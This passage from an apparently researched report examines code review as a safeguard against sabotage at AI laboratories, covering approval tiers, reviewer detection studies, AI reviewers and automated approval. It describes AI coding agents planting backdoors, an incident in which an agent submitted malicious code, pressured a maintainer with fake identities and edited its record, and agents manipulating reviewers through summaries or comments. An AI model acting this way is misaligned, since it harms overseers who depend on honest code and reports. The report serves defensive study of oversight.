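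Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 important systems, with two reviews of each change before deployment. If the report is right, Amazon's denial could still be literally true, because the rule would apply to every change to those systems, whether or not AI was used. It is unclear from the public accounts whether Amazon ever required senior approval specifically for AI-assisted code.

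Even a full account of these outages would provide little evidence about sabotage. Outages are reliability failures, and people notice them because something visibly stops working, whereas the flaw in the weights service would leave everything running. Senior engineers who are good at spotting a change that might crash the checkout will not necessarily notice one that keeps access from expiring.

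### The DORA finding on external approval

The best-known research on change approval also concerns ordinary failures. It comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a programme now part of Google Cloud that studies how teams deliver software. According to IBM, DORA draws on survey and telemetry data from thousands of teams.

The main result comes from *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Forsgren, Humble and Kim. In a passage quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *External approval ineffectiveness*, the book reports that approval by an outside manager or board was correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures, but not with the change fail rate, which is the share of changes that cause a failure in service. According to a reader's notes on the book, study-notes-dge.pages.dev's *Chapter 7*, teams that used peer review or had no approval process performed better than teams that sent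 every change to an outside body. The notes also list a fourth arrangement, outside approval only for high-risk changes, which had no significant correlation with performance.

DORA (2019) recommended peer review during development, backed by automated checks, in place of heavyweight approval. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* cites a finding that organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. However, DORA's performance measures include how often and how quickly a team delivers changes, so an approval step that takes time lowers a team's score even if it does no other harm. The finding is also a correlation, and some organisations may have set up approval boards because their systems were fragile.

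The result is still a good reason to doubt that distant committees prevent accidents. A board that sees only a summary of the weights change is unlikely to find a subtle flaw. But the result isn't evidence against having a second person review the code. In its guidance on change approval, DORA describes segregation of duties as approval by someone other than the author, which a colleague who reviews the code can provide.

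The change fail rate also cannot show whether an approval process stops sabotage, because a backdoor that works as intended looks like a successful deployment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory deploys 1,000 changes in a year. Fifty fail visibly, and one other contains a working backdoor. The change fail rate is 5%, and it would still be about 5% if a better approval process had stopped only the backdoor. An approval process with no measured effect on this rate could therefore have a large effect on sabotage, or none.

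### Which changes need two people?

Under CM-3, organisations choose which changes to control, and under CM-5(4), they choose which components require two people to approve a change. A laboratory could make both choices by defining three tiers.

Two people should approve any change that affects who can read the model weights, what the monitoring code records, how the deployment pipeline works, how training code sets a model's rewards or what an agent's own account can do. At least one of them should have had no part in the request, and at least one should know the system well. The engineer who requested the change can be one of the two, since she knows what she asked for. GitHub would not count her approval of a Copilot change, so a laboratory using Copilot would have to record her approval separately or find two other people.

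A second reviewer adds protection only by judging the code independently. If two reviewers each notice a given flaw half the time and their judgements are independent, both miss it 25% of the time. If the second approves whatever the first approved, the flaw gets through 50% of the time. The approval records look the same in both cases.

Approval from one person other than the requester is enough for most product features and internal tools. This tier is for code that cannot reach the weights, passwords or security controls, and that the laboratory can roll back without lasting harm.

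Automatic approval suits changes that a machine can show to be harmless, such as reformatting that leaves the built program identical. Few other types of change qualify. Corrections to help pages do not, because AI agents may later read those pages and act on them, and a bad page can contribute to an outage, as Amazon's outdated wiki did. Updates to outside libraries that the weights service uses do not qualify either, despite SLSA's Dependabot example, because they may bring in code that nobody at the laboratory has read.

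Software should assign the tier based on the files a change touches, not the agent's description of its work. A change that touches files in several tiers should get the highest tier. Code shared with the weights service belongs in the same tier as the service. Changes to unlisted files should go to a person.

Requiring two reviewers only for some changes could considerably reduce the number of human reviews. Suppose that in a week of 1,000 changes, 50 need two reviewers, 650 need one and 300 are approved automatically. People would then do 750 reviews, compared with 2,000 if every change needed two reviewers.

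Edits to the approval rules themselves belong in the top tier. Suppose a change to the weights service needs two approvals, but an edit to the file that sets this rule needs only one. Anyone who can get one approval can lower the requirement and then change the service. In general, if a change needs *a* approvals and an edit to its rule needs *r*, the effective requirement is min(*a*, *r*), which is zero if the rule can be edited without approval.

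This also applies to the list of files in each tier, the instructions given to an AI reviewer, and the workflow files that GitHub tells reviewers to watch especially closely. Some rules are not stored in files. For example, an administrator's setting controls whether Copilot can approve changes, and a pull request rule may not cover that setting. Under SLSA, switching off two-party review interrupts the record of continuous enforcement. That gap could reveal the lapse later but would not prevent it. A laboratory therefore also needs a second person to approve changes to these settings, and should not give any coding agent an administrator's account.

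## How often do human reviewers find security flaws and planted code?

Approval rules can guarantee that a qualified person reads a change to the weights service, but not that the person notices if it grants access that never ends. Researchers have measured how often reviewers notice flaws by giving them code with a known flaw. In the two largest experiments described here, between 3% and 65% of reviewers found a given flaw when nobody had told them to look for security problems. Those flaws imitated honest mistakes. There is much less evidence about deliberately planted code, and most of it comes from single cases.

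### Experiments with known flaws

Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to manually review a small web application that had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. None of the developers found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may be a greater willingness to report possible problems.

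Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tested 146 people online, most of them working developers. Each reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. In one version, an attacker could insert database commands through an input field, a well-known flaw called SQL injection. In the other, the program accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, which benefited the user. Both flaws come from failing to check input. The participants knew only that the study was about improving code review.

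Of the 80 people whose code had the textbook flaw, 52 (65%) found it. Only 14 of the 66 whose code had the negative-number flaw found it (21%, although the paper's text gives 18%). The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 20 people then found it. The other 60 never did, including 45 who had the negative-number version.

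The missing end date in the weights service is more like the negative-number flaw than the textbook flaw, because no line looks dangerous and the reviewer has to imagine what somebody could do with the code on day fifteen. The lower detection rate is therefore more relevant.

The warning may have helped less than it seems, because it came with a second look at the code, and no group had a second look without it. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) used a better design in *Less is More*, randomly assigning 150 people to four groups that all reviewed the same 160-line change to a user registration system. The change contained two flaws: it wrote users' passwords and email addresses to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

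One group of 33 people had no special instructions. The other three groups, 117 people in all, were told that the researchers were interested in security issues, and two of these groups also worked through a security checklist. The checklists made no significant difference, even a short one written for this change, so the table combines the three instructed groups.

| Experiment | Flaw | Found with no security prompt | Found with a security prompt |
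|---|---|---|---|
| Braz and colleagues, 2021 | SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%), after a warning and a second look |
| Braz and colleagues, 2021 | Negative number accepted | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%), after a warning and a second look |
| Braz and colleagues, 2022 | Passwords written to a log | 1 of 33 (3%) | 54 of 117 (46%), separate groups |
| Braz and colleagues, 2022 | Outdated password protection | 7 of 33 (21%) | 73 of 117 (62%), separate groups |

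Braz and colleagues summarise the 2022 result by saying that instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability. That figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. Without instructions, 8 people found at least one flaw and 25 found none, so the odds were 8/25 = 0.32. With instructions, 84 found at least one and 33 found none, giving odds of 84/33 ≈ 2.55, about eight times as high. A sentence or two of instructions still tripled the share of people who found at least one flaw, from 24% to 72%.

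These percentages can't be used as estimates for an AI laboratory. The participants were volunteers reviewing unfamiliar code with nothing at stake, and most people who opened the 2022 experiment never finished it. An engineer who maintains the weights service might do much better, or might do worse if she has a long queue of other changes to review. Every participant was given flawed code, so the experiments also don't show how often a reviewer who is looking for problems would object to a harmless change.

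### Does it matter that an AI wrote the code?

Two studies from 2026 looked at how people treat AI-written code, though neither repeated the earlier experiments. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. Some passages were labelled as AI-generated, although people had written all the code. The researchers labelled the same passage for some participants and not for others, so any difference in behaviour came from the label rather than the code.

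Participants spent longer looking at labelled code, up to 60% longer for the more complex passages. But their eyes moved across it in jumps of about the same length, which the researchers take to mean that participants read no more thoroughly. The files contained deliberate faults, but the study didn't score who found them, so it can't show whether the extra time helped participants find more.

Each label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants used it in their review. Some treated it as a requirement to check the code against. A reviewer of the weights change who sees "for two weeks" in the prompt has a reason to look for an end date. A laboratory could copy the engineer's original request from its own records, rather than from the agent's summary, and attach it to every pull request.

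In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers, then watched 14 of them complete a programming task with Google's Gemini CLI, an AI coding agent. The participants chose from three tasks, none of which mentioned security. Two of the 14 caught a security issue.

One participant read the AI's code for editing a user profile and noticed that it accepted whatever user ID came with the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. Another asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and it identified one he had not considered. The other 12 either did not review for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities, even though the researchers had just interviewed them about security.

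Two out of 14 is 14%, but the sample is too small for that percentage to mean much. Even if the 14 had been a random sample of developers doing identical work, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 43%. The researchers instead recruited through professional contacts, and participants who chose different tasks faced different flaws. One participant also said he would not have been satisfied with the same output in his real job.

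In this small qualitative study, engineers who could describe security risks in an interview did not look for them minutes later when the AI produced working code. The study shows that this can happen, and how, but it is too small to establish how common it is. It also can't establish whether the AI caused this behavior, because nobody did the same tasks without AI. The finding fits the larger experiments, in which many people could find a flaw once someone asked them to look. Bappy and colleagues suggest that AI tools move security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. If they are right, a laboratory would depend more on review, while its reviewers would lose the understanding that comes from writing the code.

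Serafini and colleagues came closer to testing sabotage when they altered ChatGPT to recommend MD5 to 76 participants, many of whom trusted the advice. Later findings differ on how much countermeasures help. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) reports that neither warnings nor changes to the prompts overcame participants' over-reliance, while Bappy and colleagues report that security prompts and guidelines reduced the use of insecure code. Both could be true if the measures helped some people but left many others still relying on the AI. The participants in Serafini's experiment were using AI advice to write code, so it does not measure how well an independent reviewer would have done.

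### People miss more when there is rarely anything to find

A reviewer at a laboratory might read thousands of harmless changes before seeing a planted flaw, if she ever sees one. Research on visual search suggests that this rarity alone could make her miss it. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find a target object in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It occurs partly because people who rarely find anything give up each search sooner.

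Planted flaws could easily be rarer than that. In the earlier invented example of two laboratories, 20 of 10,000 changes (0.2%) contained one. At that rate, a reviewer reading 20 changes a day would see one planted flaw every 25 working days on average, and nobody would tell her if she missed it.

The 30% figure can't safely be applied to code review because reviewing code differs from searching an image. Participants in the experiment knew what a target looked like and decided within seconds, whereas a code reviewer doesn't know what form a flaw will take and has to work out what the code does. The reviewer can also run the code, ask its author questions or return to it later. These differences might weaken the effect, since a careful reviewer has to follow the logic to the end whether or not they expect a problem. But it is also harder to search for something unfamiliar in the first place.

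Reviewers also find many other problems, such as unclear names and ordinary bugs, which may keep them alert, but not necessarily to security. *SecureReviewer* (2025) cites an analysis of 430,000 review comments from open-source projects in which security defects accounted for less than 1% of the discussion. Braz and colleagues cite a similar figure, about 1%, for Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser. These are shares of comments, not flaws, so they could mean that the code had few security problems or that reviewers seldom looked for them. Either way, the typical reviewer gets little practice at finding security flaws.

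None of these code review experiments varied how often flaws appeared, so they don't show whether the effect carries over. Some of it probably does, because the tendency to stop looking after many fruitless searches is not specific to images. The most encouraging result above, the gain from 24% to 72% in the 2022 experiment, came from participants who read their security instructions once, before a single review. An engineer who sees the same sentence on every pull request for a year may stop noticing it, and the gain could shrink considerably. A laboratory could counter this by planting harmless test flaws so that its reviewers sometimes find something, as airports do with luggage screeners.

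### Deliberately planted code

The best-known attempt to test reviewers with planted flaws in a real project ended badly. In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota used false identities to send a handful of patches to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The patches looked like small fixes but were meant to introduce vulnerabilities. *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits* argued that such changes could get through review. Wu and Lu said they intervened before any of the flawed code was merged.

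The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board investigated in 2021 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that the maintainers had rejected or ignored every invalid patch and that the review process had worked. The study can't provide a detection rate because it involved so few patches and there is basic disagreement about what happened to them. It does show that a stranger could get plausible but harmful changes in front of busy maintainers, though few people doubted this.

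The ethical objections were serious. The maintainers had not agreed to take part, the experiment took up their time, and a mistake could have put vulnerable code on a very large number of machines. The university's ethics board had decided that the work was not research on human subjects, which is hard to accept because the experiment was meant to test what people would do. In April 2021, the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman stopped accepting contributions from the university, and volunteers had to recheck hundreds of its earlier patches. The researchers apologised and withdrew the paper, which a leading security conference had accepted.

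A real research problem lay behind the bad decision. Reviewers find more flaws when told to look for security problems, as the 2022 experiment showed, so announcing a test's purpose in advance would distort its result. Braz and colleagues handled this by getting people's consent to a code review study and revealing its true subject afterwards. An AI laboratory could do something similar by telling its staff that tests happen from time to time and having someone outside the review who knows about each test and can block the merge.

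Evidence about malicious employees comes mainly from cases that investigators reconstructed. The CERT insider-threat programme at Carnegie Mellon University has collected many of them, some with the US Secret Service. In one, a system administrator at a defence manufacturer had put the software that ran the company's production on a single server and obtained the only backup tapes from a colleague. After the company dismissed him, code he had planted deleted the last copy of the software. The company put the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

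In that case, one person could change the system and control its backups without anyone else's agreement, so no reviewer missed the sabotage. Separation of duties would have made it much harder. CERT's wider work on software development describes similar gaps. For example, insiders inserted malicious code where nobody reviewed changes, and unauthorised code reached production through weak change control. CERT therefore recommends formal change controls.

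These cases are good evidence that missing controls make sabotage more likely. They are much weaker evidence of how well controls work when an organisation has them, because CERT learns of a case only after somebody discovers the harm. People notice destructive code like the administrator's when it runs, but a backdoor that an employee planted and never used would probably not appear in any collection of cases.

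### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, a person did stop malicious code from an AI agent during the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test runs mentioned earlier, in which the agents had internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project.

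The agent then used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was also suspicious opened it in an isolated environment for handling dangerous software, where it did no damage.

People stopped the attempts before AISI knew that anything was wrong. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and the institute's security team noticed it on 28 July because of unusual network traffic. AISI does not find the outcome reassuring, because it believes some of the attempts came close to succeeding and were stopped by alert people rather than by a technical safeguard that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

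One maintainer's refusal isn't enough to calculate a detection rate. The maintainer also had an advantage that a laboratory's reviewer would lack, because the code came from strangers, and strangers who push for approval are a familiar warning sign in open-source projects. An engineer reviewing the weights change sees code that a colleague requested from their employer's own agent, which has probably produced hundreds of good changes before. She has little reason to be suspicious unless something in the code looks wrong.

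### What makes detection more likely?

Explicit security instructions have the best experimental support. In the 2022 experiment, adding a tailored checklist that directed reviewers to the right kinds of problem produced no measurable improvement over the general instruction. Some participants said they had read the checklist only after finishing the review, or had not considered it at all. It is still worth making instructions more specific, for example by asking the reviewer to confirm that no evaluator can read the weights after day fourteen, because this takes little effort and puts the requirement in front of the reviewer.

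Relevant expertise also helps. While preparing the 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues asked two security engineers to review the change, and each found both flaws before reading the checklist. Among the participants, years of professional experience did not significantly predict success. The only person in the uninstructed group who noticed that passwords were being logged worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about this. In the Gemini sessions, the engineer who spotted the profile flaw had about two years' experience, while more senior participants missed security problems.

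A rule that a senior engineer must approve AI-assisted changes, such as the one reported at Amazon, may therefore select reviewers for the wrong quality. For the weights service, a laboratory would do better to choose someone who understands access control and has seen it fail. Regular practice may also matter. In the 2021 experiment, people who often reviewed code and people who thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own were more likely to find the flaw.

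The evidence on time is weaker. Reviewers who spent longer were more likely to find the passwords in the log, and those who were interrupted were less likely to, even after the researchers accounted for who had received instructions. Neither review time nor interruptions were clearly linked to finding the outdated password protection. This may be because reviewers can find a logged password by tracing it through the code, but they need to know already that MD5 is unsafe. Finding a flaw could also have made a review longer, since the reviewer needs time to write it up.

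The case for small changes rests mostly on common sense, because none of these experiments compared large changes with small ones. A reviewer can follow every line of a short change and is less likely to skim. If an agent submits the evaluators' new access separately from a general cleanup of the service, the missing end date is easier to notice. But the changes in both of the larger experiments were already short, at 160 lines or fewer, and most uninstructed reviewers still missed three of the four flaws. Dividing up the work can also prevent each reviewer from seeing how the pieces combine, so somebody should still read the finished service as a whole.

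A second reviewer is another option, but two people who lack the same knowledge will tend to miss the same flaw. Lack of knowledge was a common reason for missing the outdated password protection. The weights change should therefore have two reviewers with different backgrounds, such as a security engineer and the person who maintains the service.

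## How far has code review moved from people to AI?

Assigning a security engineer and a maintainer to the weights change works only if both have time to read it. AI agents make that harder because they can increase the number of changes faster than an organisation can add reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how one organisation coped.

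The study covers an unnamed mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the pull requests merged per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for two coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, and did not limit their use. It gave the researchers its records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and took no part in the analysis. The company reached the target in April 2026, when the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025.

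### Telling people from machines

He and colleagues identified AI-written changes by a "created-by-ai" label that the company uses on its pull requests. Almost no changes had the label at the start, and about 90% had it by the end. The researchers don't know how the company applies the label, and safer changes may be more likely to get it. The label also doesn't fully match the tool records, since 36 of the 113 developers with no recorded use of Cursor or Claude Code had submitted at least one labelled change.

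Automated reviews were easier to identify. The researchers looked for account names and email addresses typical of bots, and for behaviour such as posting the same text repeatedly, then checked borderline cases by hand. They also counted a review as automated if its text matched a tool's template. Bots produced about 38% of all review records, so counting them as people would have hidden much of the change. A person who pastes an AI's comments under their own name probably still counts as a human reviewer, so the human figures may be slightly too high.

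### What happened to human review

The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold from early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

The share of changes that received a substantive human review, with at least one written comment, also fell from about 39% to 21%. Silent approvals, which have no comments, stayed near 50%. These shares alone can mislead because the total number of changes grew so much. The table converts them into numbers of changes, starting from 100 before the increase. These numbers are approximate because the shares are rounded.

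| Human review of the change | Before, out of 100 changes | April 2026, out of 310 changes |
|---|---|---|
| At least one written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but approvals without comment nearly tripled, and the number of changes that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approving about twice as many without comment.

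A silent approval doesn't prove that the reviewer was careless, because the change may have been good or the reviewer may have asked about it in person. A review also counts as substantive even if its only comment is about a variable's name. Still, reviewers with twice the load probably gave each change less attention than before.

Late in the period, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, though He and colleagues do not report how many. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of all merged changes took at least 66 hours from first edit to merge, and this figure then fell. For changes with a substantive human review, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. These delays suggest that the company got faster mainly by sending a smaller share of its changes through substantive human review.

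### The code did not visibly get worse

Reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of all changes. Bug fixes grew faster than other work, but the researchers couldn't tell whether they repaired old defects or new ones. They also checked whether developers opened a bug fix in the same repository within 7 or 14 days of having a change merged. Developers did this more often after AI-written changes than after others, but they also opened new features more often, by about the same margin. They therefore seem to have been doing more work in general rather than fixing defects the AI had introduced.

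AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, after the researchers accounted for size. They also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge, and were no less likely to receive a human review. These results are compatible with the company-wide decline in human review because they compare changes made at the same time.

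He and colleagues interpret all this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. But reverts and fixes, like DORA's change fail rate, reflect only problems that somebody notices, so they provide very little evidence about sabotage. The follow-up test would also miss the flaw in the weights service. If access begins at the merge, the flaw has no effect until day fifteen, after even the longer window has closed. The extra comments provide little assurance that a reviewer would catch the flaw, since a reviewer can write several about style and overlook the end date.

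The study doesn't separate sensitive code from the rest, so the changes without human review could be mostly trivial. A company that sells customer-support software also differs from an AI laboratory, which might protect access to its weights much more strictly. A laboratory might also automate further, because it builds the AI tools and its engineers are used to trusting them.

### Evidence from Meta and open-source projects

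Meta has faced similar pressure. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year, with AI agents responsible for more than 80% of the increase. Changes submitted by people also roughly doubled in length, and fewer of them got a review within 24 hours. Meta responded with RADAR, which selects low-risk changes and approves them automatically. It has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. People review only some of the merged changes afterwards, and Adams and colleagues do not say how many.

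The evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents and found that 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from other agents, and 16% had visible human involvement. By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written changes.

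The two studies used different samples, and Agarwal and colleagues counted only merged changes. They also warn that their result depends on who counts as an independent reviewer. For 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had instructed the agent. If that developer counts, agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones; otherwise, they get less. GitHub's rule for Copilot would not count that developer's approval.

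Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked at public code from AI developers, which is closer to a laboratory's work. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no detected AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, though this gap disappears when each contributor counts equally. Humans reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes from accounts that submit hundreds of changes a quarter.

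Review comments per thousand lines of code fell by more than half between early 2024 and June 2026, whether or not AI had written the code. Longer changes could explain some of the drop, since a reviewer who writes the same number of comments on twice as much code halves the rate without doing less work. But each line still got less discussion on average, and a planted flaw may need only one line. Laboratories may also review the code they publish differently from the private systems that guard their models.

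### Why practitioners think review is getting weaker

Agarwal and colleagues also looked for causes. They collected 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads, used an AI model to label the claims in a sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026, and worked out by hand how the claimed causes fit together. They present the result as a theory for others to test. The claims are opinions, some from companies that sell review tools and some possibly written by AI.

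The shift away from human review most often starts with volume. Practitioners report that reviewers with too many changes skim them, lose motivation and eventually approve out of habit. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found a pattern consistent with this among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in 2025. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and they wrote fewer comments. Over roughly the same months, approval of human-written changes in those projects fell. Yu and colleagues favour habit as the explanation, but they had no measure of code quality, so the agents may have improved. Reviewers who relax because an agent has become more reliable are behaving reasonably, but if that agent later planted a flaw, they would be just as exposed as reviewers who approve out of habit.

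Another reported cause is that AI-written code tends to look tidy. One practitioner warned that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Clumsy code often makes reviewers look harder, and a saboteur that writes clean code removes that warning. Some practitioners, however, report reading AI-written code with extra suspicion because its quality varies.

Others complain that nobody can explain why the code was written as it was. A human author can usually say why a line is there, but a reviewer of an agent's change may have to work out the reason. The weights change is easier to explain than most because an engineer requested it and knows what she wanted, though she may not know why the agent chose a particular way of checking dates.

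Of the reported causes, loss of skill is the slowest to take effect. People learn to review code partly by writing it and partly by reading other people's code carefully, and they now do less of both. If practitioners are right about this, shallow review today produces weaker reviewers later, and a laboratory that had automated most of its review could not restore the old standard just by requiring human approval again.

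Practitioners disagree most about using AI to review code. Some say it handles routine problems so people can concentrate on what a change is for. Others say people then stop understanding the code in detail. Both could be right, depending on how much of the reviewer's job the AI takes over.

### What does a human approval still certify?

In code review, AI can summarise a change for a human reviewer, decide which changes the reviewer sees, or replace the reviewer altogether.

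When reviewers rely on a summary, a person still approves every change, but the approval shows only that they accepted the change as described. Suppose the summary of the weights change reads "gives evaluators access for two weeks". The reviewer knows the engineer wanted this and approves it. The record doesn't show whether the reviewer checked the code for the end date. The risk is greatest if the same agent wrote the change and the summary, because a dishonest agent then controls what the reviewer reads.

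AI review comments can have a similar effect even when the reviewer has the code open. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The reviews shifted the developers' attention and helped them find more minor issues, but did not increase the number of serious issues they found or save them time.

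This kind of dependence could be common at the company that He and colleagues studied, though their data can't confirm it. By the end, 84% of changes had an AI review and about 47% had a silent human approval. Those shares add up to 131%, so at least about 31% had both. Some of those approvers may have read the code closely, while others may have approved the change because the AI raised no objection.

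When AI decides which changes people see, even careful human review may cover only part of the code. Meta's RADAR works this way. Fixed rules first exclude some changes, including those to financially regulated code. A machine-learning model then scores how likely each remaining change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident, and an AI reviewer checks the code for bugs and security flaws. Changes that fail any step go to a person. Some human-written changes that pass can go live at once and get a human review later. That review provides no assurance at the time of release, and for the weights service it could come after somebody has copied the file.

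At Meta, changes that went through RADAR had a third of the revert rate of other changes and one-fiftieth of the incident rate. But RADAR approves only changes it has already rated low-risk, so we would expect low rates even if the AI reviewer contributed nothing. The risk score mainly predicts production incidents, so, like a count of reverts, it can miss sabotage.

This selection can make human review look more effective than it is. Suppose an agent plants one flaw in each of 100 changes, the selection system sends 40 of those changes to people, and they catch 20 of the flaws. The reviewers caught 50% of the flaws in the changes they saw, but only 20% of all the planted flaws. A detection rate based only on human reviews leaves out the other 60 changes.

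Finally, AI can replace the human reviewer. Meta allows this for some changes written by its own AI tool, if they come from an approved set of instructions with a clean record. These changes go live after a delay during which a person can still object, and a single well-established set of instructions can produce up to 2,000 automatically approved changes a day. People have approved only the general conditions (the instructions, the risk threshold and the list of excluded code), possibly months earlier, and everything else depends on the automated checks. The best AI reviewer that Yang and colleagues tested missed more than a quarter of known bugs in open-source code, and those were ordinary bugs rather than planted ones.

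A laboratory should therefore record AI approvals separately from human ones, and note whether the human reviewer opened the code or only a summary. Otherwise, a change can show the same green tick under all three arrangements, and an investigator who later finds the evaluators' access still open would not know whether anyone had read the code.

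## Can an AI reviewer catch sabotage by an AI author?

When no person reads a change, an AI reviewer may be the only check that compares the code with its purpose. In the most direct test so far, three AI reviewers caught 85% to 91% of the flaws that other AI models had planted on instruction. A laboratory can't assume the same rate against its own coding agent, because the test covered one kind of flaw in one kind of software. Even if a reviewer caught 90% of sabotage, nearly all of its alerts would be false because sabotage is so rare.

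### What an AI reviewer receives and returns

Rule-based scanners, which look for known patterns, are cheap and consistent, but no standard rule requires that outside evaluators lose access to model weights after fourteen days. An AI reviewer can compare the code with a written request, so it could notice that the end date is missing.

The reviewer usually receives the changed lines, the author's description and a searchable copy of the surrounding code. Some setups add test results or let it run the program. The reviewer returns a list of findings, which may be empty, each with a location and an explanation. Some tools add a verdict such as "approve" or "block". In the Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon study of ordinary bugs mentioned earlier, Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers mostly read and search. Even the best model ran code in only about 10% of its steps.

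In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the scanner CodeQL on 21 vulnerable changes that its standard security rules could apply to, and it identified none of the vulnerabilities. A scanner's advantage is that an author can't persuade it to drop a finding. An AI reviewer reads the author's descriptions and comments, and Yang and colleagues saw reviewers trust misleading ones. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents supersede human inspection, but concedes that text inside a change could manipulate the reviewer. An AI reviewer therefore needs the engineer's original request as much as a human reviewer does, and should treat everything the agent wrote as unverified.

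### Detection and false alarm rates

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on accidental vulnerabilities. Its test, SecPRBench, uses 265 flaws from widely used software such as Firefox. For nearly all of them, the reviewer sees the change that originally introduced the flaw, with no hint about what is wrong, and gets credit only if it explains the actual cause. Eight AI models each found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. One of the eight also graded the answers, though a second AI grader agreed with it on 96.9% of the reports that contained any findings.

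In about two-thirds of the misses, the reviewer flagged the right file but described the wrong problem. A person following up might find the real flaw, or might fix the wrong thing and approve the rest.

SecPRBench shows how freely the models raise problems, though it doesn't measure false alarms. The top scorer, Grok 4.6, averaged 3.1 findings per flawed change and 3.0 after the flaw had been repaired. Some of those findings may be real problems of another kind, but the fact that a reviewer found something is very weak evidence that a change contains a serious flaw.

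Chen and colleagues did include harmless changes when they tested their own tool, PRGuard. They used 63 vulnerable changes, drawn from project histories and published security fixes, and 50 harmless changes containing the complete fix. With one underlying model, PRGuard blocked 43 of the vulnerable changes (68%) and 5 of the harmless ones (10%). With another, it blocked 49 (78%) and 4 (8%). Fifty changes is a small sample, and 5 false alarms out of 50 is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 3% to 22%. The rate could be lower on routine work, because all the harmless changes dealt with security.

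In the same study, CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, blocked 24 of 31 vulnerable changes but named the actual vulnerability in only 16. The gap was widest when the flaw was a missing protection, as in the weights example. CodeRabbit blocked 9 of 14 such changes and named the flaw in 3. A block for the wrong reason at least gives an honest author more time to find the flaw, but a dishonest agent could fix the named problem and resubmit the change with the planted flaw untouched.

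### Flaws that an AI planted on purpose

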